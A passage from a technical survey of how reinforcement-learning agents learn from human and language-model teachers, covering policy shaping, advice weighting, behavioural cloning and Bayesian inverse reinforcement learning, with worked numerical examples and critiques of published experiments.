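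An experiment on a larger version of Frogger, with a 6×6 grid, four cars and 33,360 states, tested whether the settings would carry over. With moderate feedback, Advise still learned faster than Bayesian Q-learning alone over 50,000 games, while the other three methods had almost no effect. Their weight B decays at a fixed rate per step, so in a longer task the advice fades before the agent has learned enough to replace it. A slower decay could have fixed this, but Advise needed no such change.

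The larger game also required a teacher that no person could match. To produce the teacher's labels, Griffith and colleagues ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times, with 50,000 games in each run, and took the highest-valued action in every state.

Small games were typical of the field. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) list grid worlds and Pac-Man with a small state space as the testbeds that human-computer interaction researchers used. They also point out that policy shaping helps only if the teacher knows a nearly optimal policy, and call for more research on the effect of feedback quality.

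### Twenty-six human teachers

Cederborg and colleagues replaced the program with 26 volunteers, mainly to see whether real people's labels were good enough. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The experimenters had played these games in advance, so everyone judged the same actions. An agent then learned to play on each of two boards over 1,000 games, with one volunteer's labels available from the start and C set to 0.7.

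The score was the average quality of the agent's policy over those 1,000 games:

| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The agent scored 8 percent higher with people's labels than without a teacher on one board, and 17 percent higher on the other. It always found an optimal policy eventually, so these gains reflect faster learning.

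People taught better than the simulated teacher, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected the opposite. The simulated teacher used a single winning policy, obtained from Q-learning, and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves that would also have won. People approved of several good strategies. The simulated teacher was still useful because it gave correct labels when only one move would escape the ghost. The result shows that a teacher who makes mistakes but recognises many good strategies can be better than one who recognises only one. It doesn't show that people make few mistakes.

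The published confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat 30 runs per volunteer as 30 independent results. But even if all the variation came from differences between volunteers, the margins of error would be about 6 points on one board and 22 on the other, which are smaller than the 18 and 41 points by which people beat the simulated teacher.

The volunteers gave no label about 30 percent of the time, so the experimenters also examined what silence means. After the first round of videos, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Both groups then judged mirror images of the earlier videos. The labels from the "silence is good" group were less useful, and the agent's performance fell back to about the level of the simulated teacher.

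In a separate comparison, the experimenters kept the instructions the same and changed how the agent interpreted silence. Counting silence as a "right" label improved learning, even when the people giving the labels had been told that silence meant "bad". This may be due more to the videos than to the people. Pac-Man won some of the recorded games, while a random player almost always dies, so nearly any action in the videos was better than a random one. Labelling every action in the videos "good" also worked significantly better than labelling them all "bad".

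The volunteers judged recordings instead of teaching a live agent, so they couldn't become frustrated with an agent that didn't respond to their feedback. The recordings paused after each move, which avoided late labels.

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) compared two agents that people trained by voice to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a Minecraft-like world. One agent used policy shaping and learned from praise and criticism. The other obeyed instructions such as "go right" immediately, kept going for several steps, and followed the same instruction whenever it returned to those states. Participants found the second agent less frustrating, clearer and more intelligent.

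The instruction-following agent also learned faster with a simulated teacher. Krening gave both agents the same knowledge, but the policy-shaping agent received it as labels, "right" if it happened to take the advised action and "wrong" otherwise. An agent that is told an action is right only after trying it will naturally take longer to learn. The instruction-following agent was also built to obey, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of instructions from that of obedience. Krening reports that following advice only some of the time increases frustration, since people think the agent is ignoring them. Any method that weighs advice against experience will sometimes go against the advice, but an agent that always obeys can't correct a teacher's mistakes.

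### Replacing the tally with a neural network

Advise tallies labels separately for each state, which doesn't help when the agent almost never visits the same state twice. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) introduced Deep Policy Shaping, which replaces the tally with a neural network that can apply a label from one state to similar ones. Given a state, the network outputs an estimate y, for each action, of the probability that the action is optimal.

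The training method includes the teacher's consistency. If an action is optimal with probability y, a "right" label has probability

yC + (1−y)(1−C)

and a "wrong" label has the remaining probability. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it has seen as likely as possible. At C = 1 this is ordinary classification, and at C = 0.5 the labels have no effect.

This method uses the same model of the teacher as Advise but doesn't produce the same estimate. After a single "right" label with C = 0.8, Advise gives an action judged alone an 80 percent chance of being optimal. A network free to fit that one label would output 100 percent, because that value of y makes the label most likely. To guard against overconfidence, Wei and colleagues averaged several output layers that share most of one network, and limited the outputs to a range around 0.5 that shrinks over time. The agent multiplies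 these outputs by its own policy, so as they approach 0.5, the agent comes to rely on experience alone, no matter how much evidence the teacher has given.

The test used a simulated two-joint robot arm that had five possible actions and earned a reward only when its tip was very close to a target. The teacher was a fully trained copy of the learner. Wei and colleagues compared Deep Policy Shaping with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values with a neural network and had no teacher, and with DQN-TAMER, which learns from labels and reward but doesn't account for how reliable the labels are. They averaged the results over 100 random settings because tuning such a system with a human teacher would be impractical for most people.

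With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping collected 16 percent more reward during training than the DQN and 11 percent more than DQN-TAMER. With 75 percent correct labels, it collected 4 percent more than each, which was not a statistically significant difference. With 60 percent correct labels, it collected slightly less than the DQN, again not significantly, while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than an agent with no teacher. Modelling the noise did more to protect the agent from bad labels than to help it learn from them.

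Tuning improved Deep Policy Shaping's results. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer version of the work by the same three authors, also reports the best of ten settings for each method. At its best setting, Deep Policy Shaping beat the DQN by 35 percent with perfect labels and by 15 percent with 75 percent correct labels. However, picking the best of ten makes any method look better, and the DQN kept a single setting throughout. Deep Policy Shaping was also given the true proportion of correct labels in every test.

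### Advice with a stated uncertainty

A single value of C treats all of a teacher's advice as equally reliable. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) instead attaches an uncertainty to each piece of advice. It uses subjective logic, which represents an opinion by a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that sum to one.

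Their test was Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The adviser rates a square from −2 (avoid) to +2 (go there). A rating of +2 with u = 0.5 becomes b = 0.5 and d = 0. If the agent moves to that square with probability p, its own opinion has belief p, disbelief 1−p and no uncertainty. The fusion rule removes the part of the two opinions that conflicts and rescales the rest. Because the agent's opinion has no uncertainty, the rule reduces to

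new odds = old odds × (1−d)/(1−b)

An agent choosing evenly among four moves gives each one odds of 1 to 3. The +2 rating doubles the advised move's odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4. The other three moves still have 0.25 each, so rescaling all four to sum to 1 brings the advised move to about 0.35.

This is close to what Advise does with a label. A +2 rating multiplies the odds by 1/u, the same factor as a "right" label from a teacher with consistency C = 1/(1+u). An uncertainty u of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a C of 67 percent, and 0.8 to only 56 percent. Unlike Advise, the method uses the advice once, before learning starts, and rewards can then change the policy.

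On a 12×12 lake, an agent without advice reached the goal in an average of 698 out of 10,000 attempts. With one person's ratings of a tenth of the squares, it succeeded 9,768 times at u = 0, 6,121 times at u = 0.4 and 1,126 times at u = 0.8. The improvement was not statistically significant at u = 0.6 or above.

The human adviser was one of the authors, who had full information about the lake, and the experimenters set the uncertainty, u, by hand. Changing u changed how much the agent trusted the advice but not the quality of the advice. The experiment therefore measures what an agent loses by distrusting a well-informed adviser, but doesn't test whether a high u protects an agent from an adviser who is guessing.

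### Language models as advisers

People tire of giving advice, but a model trained on their explanations can supply it instead. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, trained a network on 1,741 explanations that online workers had written for moves in Frogger. The network generated written advice from the game screen, and another network converted the advice and the image into a score for each action. The agent took a weighted average of these scores and its own, and the weight on the advice fell in fixed steps to zero by about the 6,000th game. The advised agent quickly learned a decent policy, while an agent without advice struggled for its first 3,000 games.

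A fixed schedule reduces the weight of good and bad advice alike. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, let the weight depend on how uncertain the adviser is in each state. They trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to choose the best action from a written description of a grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. To estimate BERT's uncertainty, they ran it several times with a random tenth of its units switched off and averaged the resulting action probabilities. The entropy H of the average measures how spread out it is, from 0 when one action has all the probability to 1 when all actions are equally likely. The agent then acts on

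π(a) = (1−H) × π_adviser(a) + H × π_agent(a)

This weighted sum behaves differently from the product that Advise uses when a confident adviser is wrong. Suppose the adviser gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so that H is about 0.36. From experience, the agent gives the second action a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.02. The agent then picks the adviser's favourite 58 percent of the time under the weighted sum and 27 percent of the time under the product. If the agent becomes completely certain that the second action is best, it never picks the adviser's favourite under the product, but still picks it 58 percent of the time under the weighted sum. H measures only the adviser's uncertainty, so the agent's experience can never outweigh confident advice in the weighted sum.

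In a 4×4 grid, the total reward over training was 4,319 with this method, 2,978 when the adviser's weight fell steadily to zero, and 938 without advice. Running BERT once instead of averaging several runs gave 4,240, so the better uncertainty estimate from averaging added only 2 percent. Most of the gain over the fixed schedule therefore came from letting the weight vary between states. In a smaller and easier grid, the agent collected slightly less reward, which Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute to greater overconfidence in the adviser.

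Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, kept the weighted sum and improved the adviser. They trained BERT on solutions from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, until it agreed with A* 99 percent of the time. In an 8×8 grid, their agent reached the goal in 99.7 percent of 1,000 attempts. It succeeded in 72.3 percent when BERT ran only once per action, and never without advice.

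These figures are weak evidence about learning. In the 4×4 grid, the agent took 7,286 steps over 1,000 attempts, or about seven per attempt, so it was already taking short routes almost from the start. An adviser that nearly always knows the best move could probably have found such routes alone, and the paper doesn't report how BERT performs without the agent. A* had also solved the task before training began. The main results come from a single random seed, as do those of Shoaeinaeini and Harrison. Running BERT eight times for every action also multiplies the computation needed for advice by eight.

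A general-purpose model avoids the need for a separate solver. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to suggest better actions for situations that a learning robot had recently met. Training rewarded the robot's policy for matching the suggestions, except where the policy already favored the suggested action. This part of the training ended after 30,000 steps, usually out of 500,000, so that mistaken suggestions would not hold the robot back permanently.

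Wu and colleagues compared action advice with two methods that use a vision-language model to judge behaviour and build a reward function from its judgments. On three simulated manipulation tasks, action advice did about as well on two and better on the third. It needed three queries covering 1,500 recorded situations, while the other methods made 5,000 queries each, covering 250,000 and 640,000 situations. Using action advice, a physical robot arm learned to reach a target in about 3,000 interactions and to push a cube into place in 30,000 to 50,000. Giving the advice too much weight reduced performance. In one drawer-opening task, performance peaked at a weight of 50 and dropped noticeably at 100.

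### When advice is not worth its cost

Every query to a large model takes time and costs money, and a wrong answer can set the agent back. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) studied when an agent should ask for advice. They argue that uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because an agent in an unfamiliar state doesn't need advice if every plausible estimate of the Q-values favours the same action, while in a familiar state a small error in those estimates could change which action it chooses.

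Their agent predicts the answers the adviser might give and what it would do after each one. It then estimates how much better those decisions would be than acting without advice, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result exceeds the penalty for asking. It uses a separate check to decide whether to follow the answer.

The advisers were two small versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple navigation problems. With the smaller adviser on a task called GoToObj, the average results over 20 runs of 60 episodes were:

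| When the agent asks | Average return | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| When the estimated benefit exceeds the cost | 0.122 | 75 |

Always asking the adviser was worse than never asking because the adviser's mistakes kept overriding the agent's improving policy. Selective asking raised the return by about 0.03 with either adviser, so the larger model brought no additional benefit. On a second task, GoToLocal, selective asking brought no measurable gain, though the agent made about 60 queries.

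The gain on GoToObj seems to come from asking rarely, not from choosing the right moments. Shihab and colleagues gave other agents the same number of queries and had them ask at random or as early as possible. Choosing when to ask beat random asking in only one of the four combinations of task and adviser, and it never clearly beat asking early. The approach did choose good moments in a small artificial task where the experimenters could calculate the exact value of each query, so the problem appears to be estimating that value in more realistic tasks.

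The check on answers also slightly reduced the return on both tasks, because it made the agent reject so much good advice. When the experimenters deliberately corrupted half the answers, the check accepted about 47 percent of the corrupted ones and 65 percent of the correct ones. In a longer run on GoToObj, selective asking led at episodes 60 and 120, but by episode 500 its advantage over never asking had fallen to 0.016, with a margin of error of 0.022.

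## How can a teacher's goals be inferred, and what policy follows from them?

The methods described so far estimate which actions a teacher approves of. An agent can also try to infer the teacher's goals, then plan its own way to achieve them. This requires more computation and stronger assumptions, but the agent learns how much each choice matters, which the product rule ignores, and it may act well in situations the teacher never showed it.

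### Copying actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*. The agent fits a policy that predicts the teacher's action from the state, usually by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This method needs no reward, no model of the environment and no theory of why the teacher acted that way.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that in all versions, the policy's own errors, such as a slightly misaligned grip, can lead it into states that no demonstration covers.

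Suppose a clone errs on 1 percent of the steps it takes while still on the teacher's path, and each step is worth one point. If a single error can ruin every later step, the clone can lose up to about 0.01 × H²/2 points on a task with H steps. That is 2 of the 20 points in a 20-step task and 50 of the 100 points in a 100-step task, so making the task five times longer makes the bound 25 times larger.

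Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this quadratic growth can be avoided. With the logarithmic objective above, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to H if the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner can represent the teacher's policy and applies the same rule at every step. Having the teacher correct the agent during training can't improve on this without further assumptions. But a softmax teacher is partly random, and Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for random teachers. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure, and proposes changing the data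 and predicting several actions at a time.

A clone also estimates what the teacher does, not what the teacher is aiming at. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) describes a Bayesian version of cloning, in which the agent has a belief about the teacher's action probabilities in each state and doesn't assume that the teacher acts well. If the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each turn, then after seeing the porter turn left twice and right once, it gives a 60 percent chance that the porter's next turn is left. The 71 percent calculated earlier for the same porter was the probability that left is the better hallway.

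Šošić and colleagues argue that inferring goals often means solving a harder problem than the task requires. Someone looking for fraud or a mechanical fault only needs to know how a system usually behaves, and that system may not be optimising anything. They also warn that an agent will generalise wrongly from a goal it has misunderstood.

### Inferring the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour the reward that explains it. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which features of the route made the expert take it. If roadworks close the junction, an agent needs some estimate of those features to choose a sensible detour.

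The Bayesian form, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior over reward functions R and updates it on the demonstrations D:

P(R|D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(a|s,R)

The product runs over all the recorded pairs of states and actions. Each factor comes from the softmax model of the teacher:

P(a|s,R) = exp(β Q*(s,a;R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b;R))

Q*(s,a;R) is the optimal Q-value if R is the true reward, and the denominator sums over every available action b. The formula assumes that the teacher's choices are independent given R, and that the teacher and the agent observe the same state. The agent must also know β or estimate it along with R.

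The designer can use the prior to encode what they know about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, and a Gaussian or Laplacian one when most states probably have negligible rewards. For a task with a few goal states, they suggest a prior that favours rewards near the two extremes. In their adventure games, where similar situations tend to have similar rewards, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states.

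The derivation treats the softmax denominator as a constant, although it depends on the reward function R. Without the denominator, a reward function that assigns a high value to every action is judged more probable, even though only the differences in value between actions are evidence of the teacher's goal. Later papers keep the denominator.

### Why the calculation is expensive

Evaluating the formula for a candidate reward function requires Q*, and computing Q* means solving the whole planning problem for that function. A building with 100 locations has at least 100 unknown rewards. Trying ten values for each would give at least 10^100 candidates, too many for the agent to check.

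Ramachandran and Amir therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a distribution by taking a random walk. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts with a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. If the changed version has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If it is only a third as probable, the walk moves there a third of the time and otherwise stays where it is. After enough steps, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step compares only two reward functions, so the agent never has to add up the probabilities of all of them.

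PolicyWalk also avoids solving each planning problem from scratch. It stores the best policy for the current reward, and for a fixed policy the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so updating them takes little computation. If the old policy is no longer optimal after the reward changes, a few steps of policy improvement are usually enough to find one that is.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the repeated planning altogether. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, samples mainly Q-values and computes the rewards from them:

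R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s′,b)]

Here s′ is the next state. For example, if an action has a Q-value of 9 and leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10, then at γ = 0.9 its immediate reward must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Computing a reward from Q-values takes one subtraction, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires planning many steps ahead. Random walks still become slow when there are many unknowns.

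*Variational inference* replaces the walk with an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the agent looks for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. The agent can't calculate that divergence directly, but Zhou and colleagues explain that it can instead maximise a quantity that rises when the distribution fits the data better and falls as the distribution moves away from the prior.

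*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) combines this with the shortcut from Q-values to rewards in a method called QVIRL. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each Q-value, and the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because the teacher's behaviour depends only on differences between Q-values, so the agent can be unsure of their overall level but fairly sure which action is better. QVIRL approximates the average of a softmax over Gaussian values and the maximum of several such values, because neither has a simple exact formula.

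The tests used 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, each with five short demonstrations from a softmax teacher. If an agent's uncertainty is accurate, its 90 percent intervals should contain the true reward about 90 percent of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 89 percent of the time, QVIRL's 90 percent, and those of AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of each Q-value, 52 percent. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, the resulting policies scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

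QVIRL can also learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, both Atari games. Behavioural cloning scored 19.1 and 597, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. In these games, QVIRL's full posterior did not lead to better play than IQ-Learn's single estimate. The posterior was more useful for deciding which demonstrations to request from the teacher. In a simulated lunar lander, choosing their starting points by expected benefit worked much better than choosing them at random. The teachers in the grid worlds and Atari games were programs that followed the softmax model, so those results don't show how well the method works when a human teacher makes mistakes.

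### The best action may be one the teacher never took

After the agent has a posterior over rewards, it has to choose a policy. Suppose a robot can leave a parcel at the front desk, on a shelf halfway down the corridor, or in the workshop. If the teacher wants parcels near the front desk, the three places are worth 10, 8 and 0 points. If the teacher wants them near the workshop, they are worth 0, 8 and 10. The robot assigns equal probability to the two goals and assumes β = 0.1.

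Each choice ends the task, so the Q-values equal these rewards and no planning is needed. A teacher with this β chooses the best place 46 percent of the time, the shelf 37 percent and the worst place 17 percent. The teacher is therefore e^(0.1 × 10), or about 2.7, times as likely to use the front desk under the front-desk goal as under the other goal. One such demonstration raises the front-desk goal's probability to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 88 percent.

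| Front-desk demonstrations | Probability of the front-desk goal | Expected value: desk, shelf, workshop | Probability of being the best place: desk, shelf, workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0, 8.0, 5.0 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 7.3, 8.0, 2.7 | 0.73, 0, 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8.8, 8.0, 1.2 | 0.88, 0, 0.12 |

After one demonstration, the robot should use the shelf because it is nearly as good as the best place under each goal, even though it is the best under neither and the teacher never used it. After two demonstrations, the robot should use the front desk, because the probability of the front-desk goal is then above 80 percent, the threshold at which the front desk becomes the better choice.

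Ramachandran and Amir prove a general version of this rule. For any fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the rewards, so averaging the return over the possible reward functions gives the same result as calculating it once with the mean reward function. The agent can therefore find the policy with the highest expected return by solving a single planning problem with the posterior mean of R.

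Other rules average less than the 8 points that the shelf earns for certain. After one demonstration, a robot that copies the teacher or plans for the most probable goal will use the front desk and average 7.3 points. A probability-of-optimality policy uses the front desk 73 percent of the time and the workshop 27 percent, and averages 6.1. Even the teacher, who knows the goal, makes enough mistakes to average only 7.6.

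Using the probability-of-optimality policy in the product rule would give the shelf zero probability, however strongly the robot's own experience favoured it. Advise avoids zeros by allowing that any action could be the best one, but here neither goal makes the shelf the best place. Adding an unlikely third goal for which the shelf is best would give it a small probability instead, but the product rule would still put the shelf at a disadvantage because it is rarely the best choice, however good it usually is.

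The right choice also depends on β. If the robot assumed β = 0.2, a single demonstration would make it 88 percent sure of the front-desk goal, and it would skip the shelf. Bajgar and colleagues also tested more cautious policies, which maximise the average return over the worst 10 percent of the posterior. In this example, a robot following such a policy would need four front-desk demonstrations before it stopped using the shelf.

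Planning for the average reward, like planning with the mean MDP, ignores the value of what the robot might learn. If the robot could see its own reward and had two parcels to deliver after a single demonstration, trying the front desk first would average 17.3 points, compared with 16 for using the shelf twice.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

In the parcel example, more demonstrations would eventually reveal the goal. But often no amount of data from one environment can identify the reward.

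Suppose a robot watches a porter leave a loading dock by the left hallway, which leads to the office, instead of the right, which leads to a storeroom. Reaching the office may be worth 10 points, or entering the left hallway may be worth 10 and the office nothing. Ignoring discounting, turning left is worth 10 and turning right 0 under both explanations, so a softmax teacher would behave identically and the robot could not learn which is true, however long it watched.

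This is an example of *potential shaping*, which assigns any number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel along the route, apart from a term that depends on the starting state, so every Q-value in state s falls by φ(s) and the differences between actions stay the same. In the porter's building, setting φ to 10 in the left hallway and 0 everywhere else turns the first explanation into the second. The ambiguity is even greater for an agent that assumes a perfect teacher, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

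The ambiguity is harmless as long as the building stays the same, because both explanations send the robot left. But if builders swap the far ends of the hallways, the left one will lead to the storeroom. A robot that values the office will then turn right, while one that values the left hallway will deliver the parcel to the storeroom. The two rewards were equivalent only in the old layout, which is a problem because the main appeal of inferring a reward is being able to use it somewhere new.

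### Watching the teacher in several environments

The robot could settle the question by watching the porter in the rearranged building. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The agent in this paper estimates how much a demonstration in each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward it knows least about, then requests one in the most informative environment.

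They tested this on random tasks with 20 states and five actions. The agent saw 100 demonstrations in up to ten environments, then faced 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest loss in the new environments compared with optimal behaviour, multiplied by 100. The training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree in the "uniform" sets, while some were much more alike than others in the "mixed" sets.

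| How the agent learned | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When demonstrations came from only one environment, inferring the reward transferred worse than copying actions. Even when they rotated through ten mixed environments, inferring the reward was barely better than copying actions from one. These results are evidence against the common claim that a reward transfers better than a policy. Whether it does depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about the reward.

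In another test, with 100 random mazes, the agent that chose its own environments did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that rotated through the mazes did after 100 demonstrations. The first agent often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable.

More demonstrations in the training environments won't resolve uncertainty about a part of the reward that none of those environments reveal, and a new environment may depend on that part. The mathematical guarantees assume a softmax-like expert with a known level of randomness, and they cover a version of the method that first rotates through the environments. That version did slightly worse in the tests, with losses of 2.93 and 13.63.

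Changing the teacher's companions can have the same effect as changing the building. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider people who care partly about their own rewards and partly other people's. Someone who helps a colleague might care about the colleague or might enjoy the task. Watching the same person in different groups can separate the two explanations, because each group responds differently to that person's actions. One of their methods first infers how each person behaves and then which rewards could explain that behavior, without assuming that people are rational.

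Another option is to restrict which rewards the agent considers. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for goals that change over time by assuming that they change rarely or depend on a small set of shared features. However, the demonstrations may not show whether these assumptions are true.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

An agent that has seen only one environment must choose among all the rewards consistent with the teacher's behaviour, which form the *feasible set*. Lazzati and Metelli compare several ways to use this set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). Many algorithms pick any member, which works only if they happen to pick a good one. An agent can also minimise its loss under the worst member, an approach they develop in *Robustness in the Face of Partial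 Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), but this can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. In *Generalizing Behavior*, they therefore recommend minimising the average loss across the set.

An average requires a prior, and a uniform prior over rewards can still favor one action over another. Suppose turning right ends the trip, while turning left leads to a choice of two doors. Each turn and each door has a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Ignoring discounting, an agent with this prior gives left a 64 percent chance of being the better turn before it sees any demonstration, because the teacher could then pick the better of the two doors.

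Lazzati and Metelli prefer a prior that makes every possible policy equally likely. To get one, they limit the size of the values that a reward function produces, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. The average of all the feasible rewards, called the *reward centroid*, then has a simple formula. For a perfect teacher who always takes the same action in a state, it gives 1 to each demonstrated action and 0 to the alternatives in the same state. For a softmax teacher, it is

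R(s,a) = log [π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)]

where π is the teacher's policy. A porter who turns left 71 percent of the time gives a reward of 0 for turning left and about −0.9 for turning right. The agent can estimate all of this by counting actions, with no random walk and no planning. If the model of the teacher is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal for the teacher's true reward.

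In a new environment there is no such guarantee, because the centroid rewards the robot for doing what the teacher did. In the rearranged building, it gives a point for turning left and none for turning right, so the robot goes to the storeroom. Similarly, when Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every movement action in simulated grids, the new policies mostly replayed the teacher's actions. Unlike in behavioural cloning, the agent plans, so it can respect new constraints or try to return to states it has seen. But averaging doesn't identify what the teacher wanted. Lazzati and Metelli's prior is also neutral only in the environment it was built for, and may favour some policies over others elsewhere.

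### Learning from several imperfect teachers

The feasible set can also be built from teachers who are all far from optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each teacher a limit ε on how much worse than optimal their behaviour can be. The agent keeps only the rewards under which every teacher stays within their limit. Each new teacher can rule out rewards but never adds any, and the true reward stays in the set as long as the limits are correct.

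The feasible-set method is useful when teachers have different strengths. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts, where each teacher knew about only one portal. They compared it with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a softmax-like model of the teacher. They scored each method by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward, so lower is better. Going from one teacher to 20 reduced the score from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

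The softmax-like method failed because it tends to assign high rewards to common actions. At each portal, 19 of the 20 teachers walked past, so walking past looked right in the combined data. The feasible-set method doesn't treat the majority's choice as evidence that it is right. A teacher can ignore a valuable portal without contradicting the true reward if the loss is within that teacher's limit.

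In a second test, five teachers each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from their examples to score answers. With all five teachers, it scored the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 percent across the different numbers of teachers, worse than the 50 percent that a constant score would achieve.

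The feasible set still contains useless rewards, such as one that gives every action the same value, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Kim and colleagues select the reward that most favours the teachers over a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random or, for a language model, the model before training. They note that the limits on the teachers' errors may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results. A limit that is too loose leaves more rewards to choose from, while one that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

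## How can demonstrations and experience update one shared belief?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses only the teacher's behaviour. An agent that also earns rewards can treat the behaviour and the rewards as evidence about the same unknown world. It keeps a single belief over possible worlds and updates it with evidence from either source. It then derives one policy from that belief, rather than forming a separate policy for each source and merging them.

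Let w be a possible world, meaning a full set of rewards and transition probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | demonstrations, rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstrations | w) × P(rewards | w)

This formula also assumes independence, but a weaker kind than the product rule does. It assumes that someone who already knew everything about the world would learn nothing more about the rewards from the demonstrations. The product rule assumes this even of someone who knows only which action is best.

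### Two sources that agree for incompatible reasons

The difference can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the parcel robot considers three floor plans equally likely. The left hallway is best under plans 1 and 2, and the right hallway is best under plan 3. The porter's demonstration has a probability of 0.9 under plan 1, 0.1 under plan 2 and 0.5 under plan 3. The robot's own experience has a probability of 0.1 under plan 1, 0.9 under plan 2 and 0.5 under plan 3.

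| Belief | Plan 1 (left best) | Plan 2 (left best) | Plan 3 (right best) | Chance that left is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After the demonstration alone | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After experience alone | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After both | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The demonstration and the robot's experience each give left a 67 percent chance of being best. The product rule combines these into 80 percent, but the shared belief gives left only 42 percent because the two sources support it through different plans. The demonstration supports left through plan 1, which experience makes unlikely, while experience supports left through plan 2, which the demonstration makes unlikely. Plan 3 fits both pieces of evidence fairly well.

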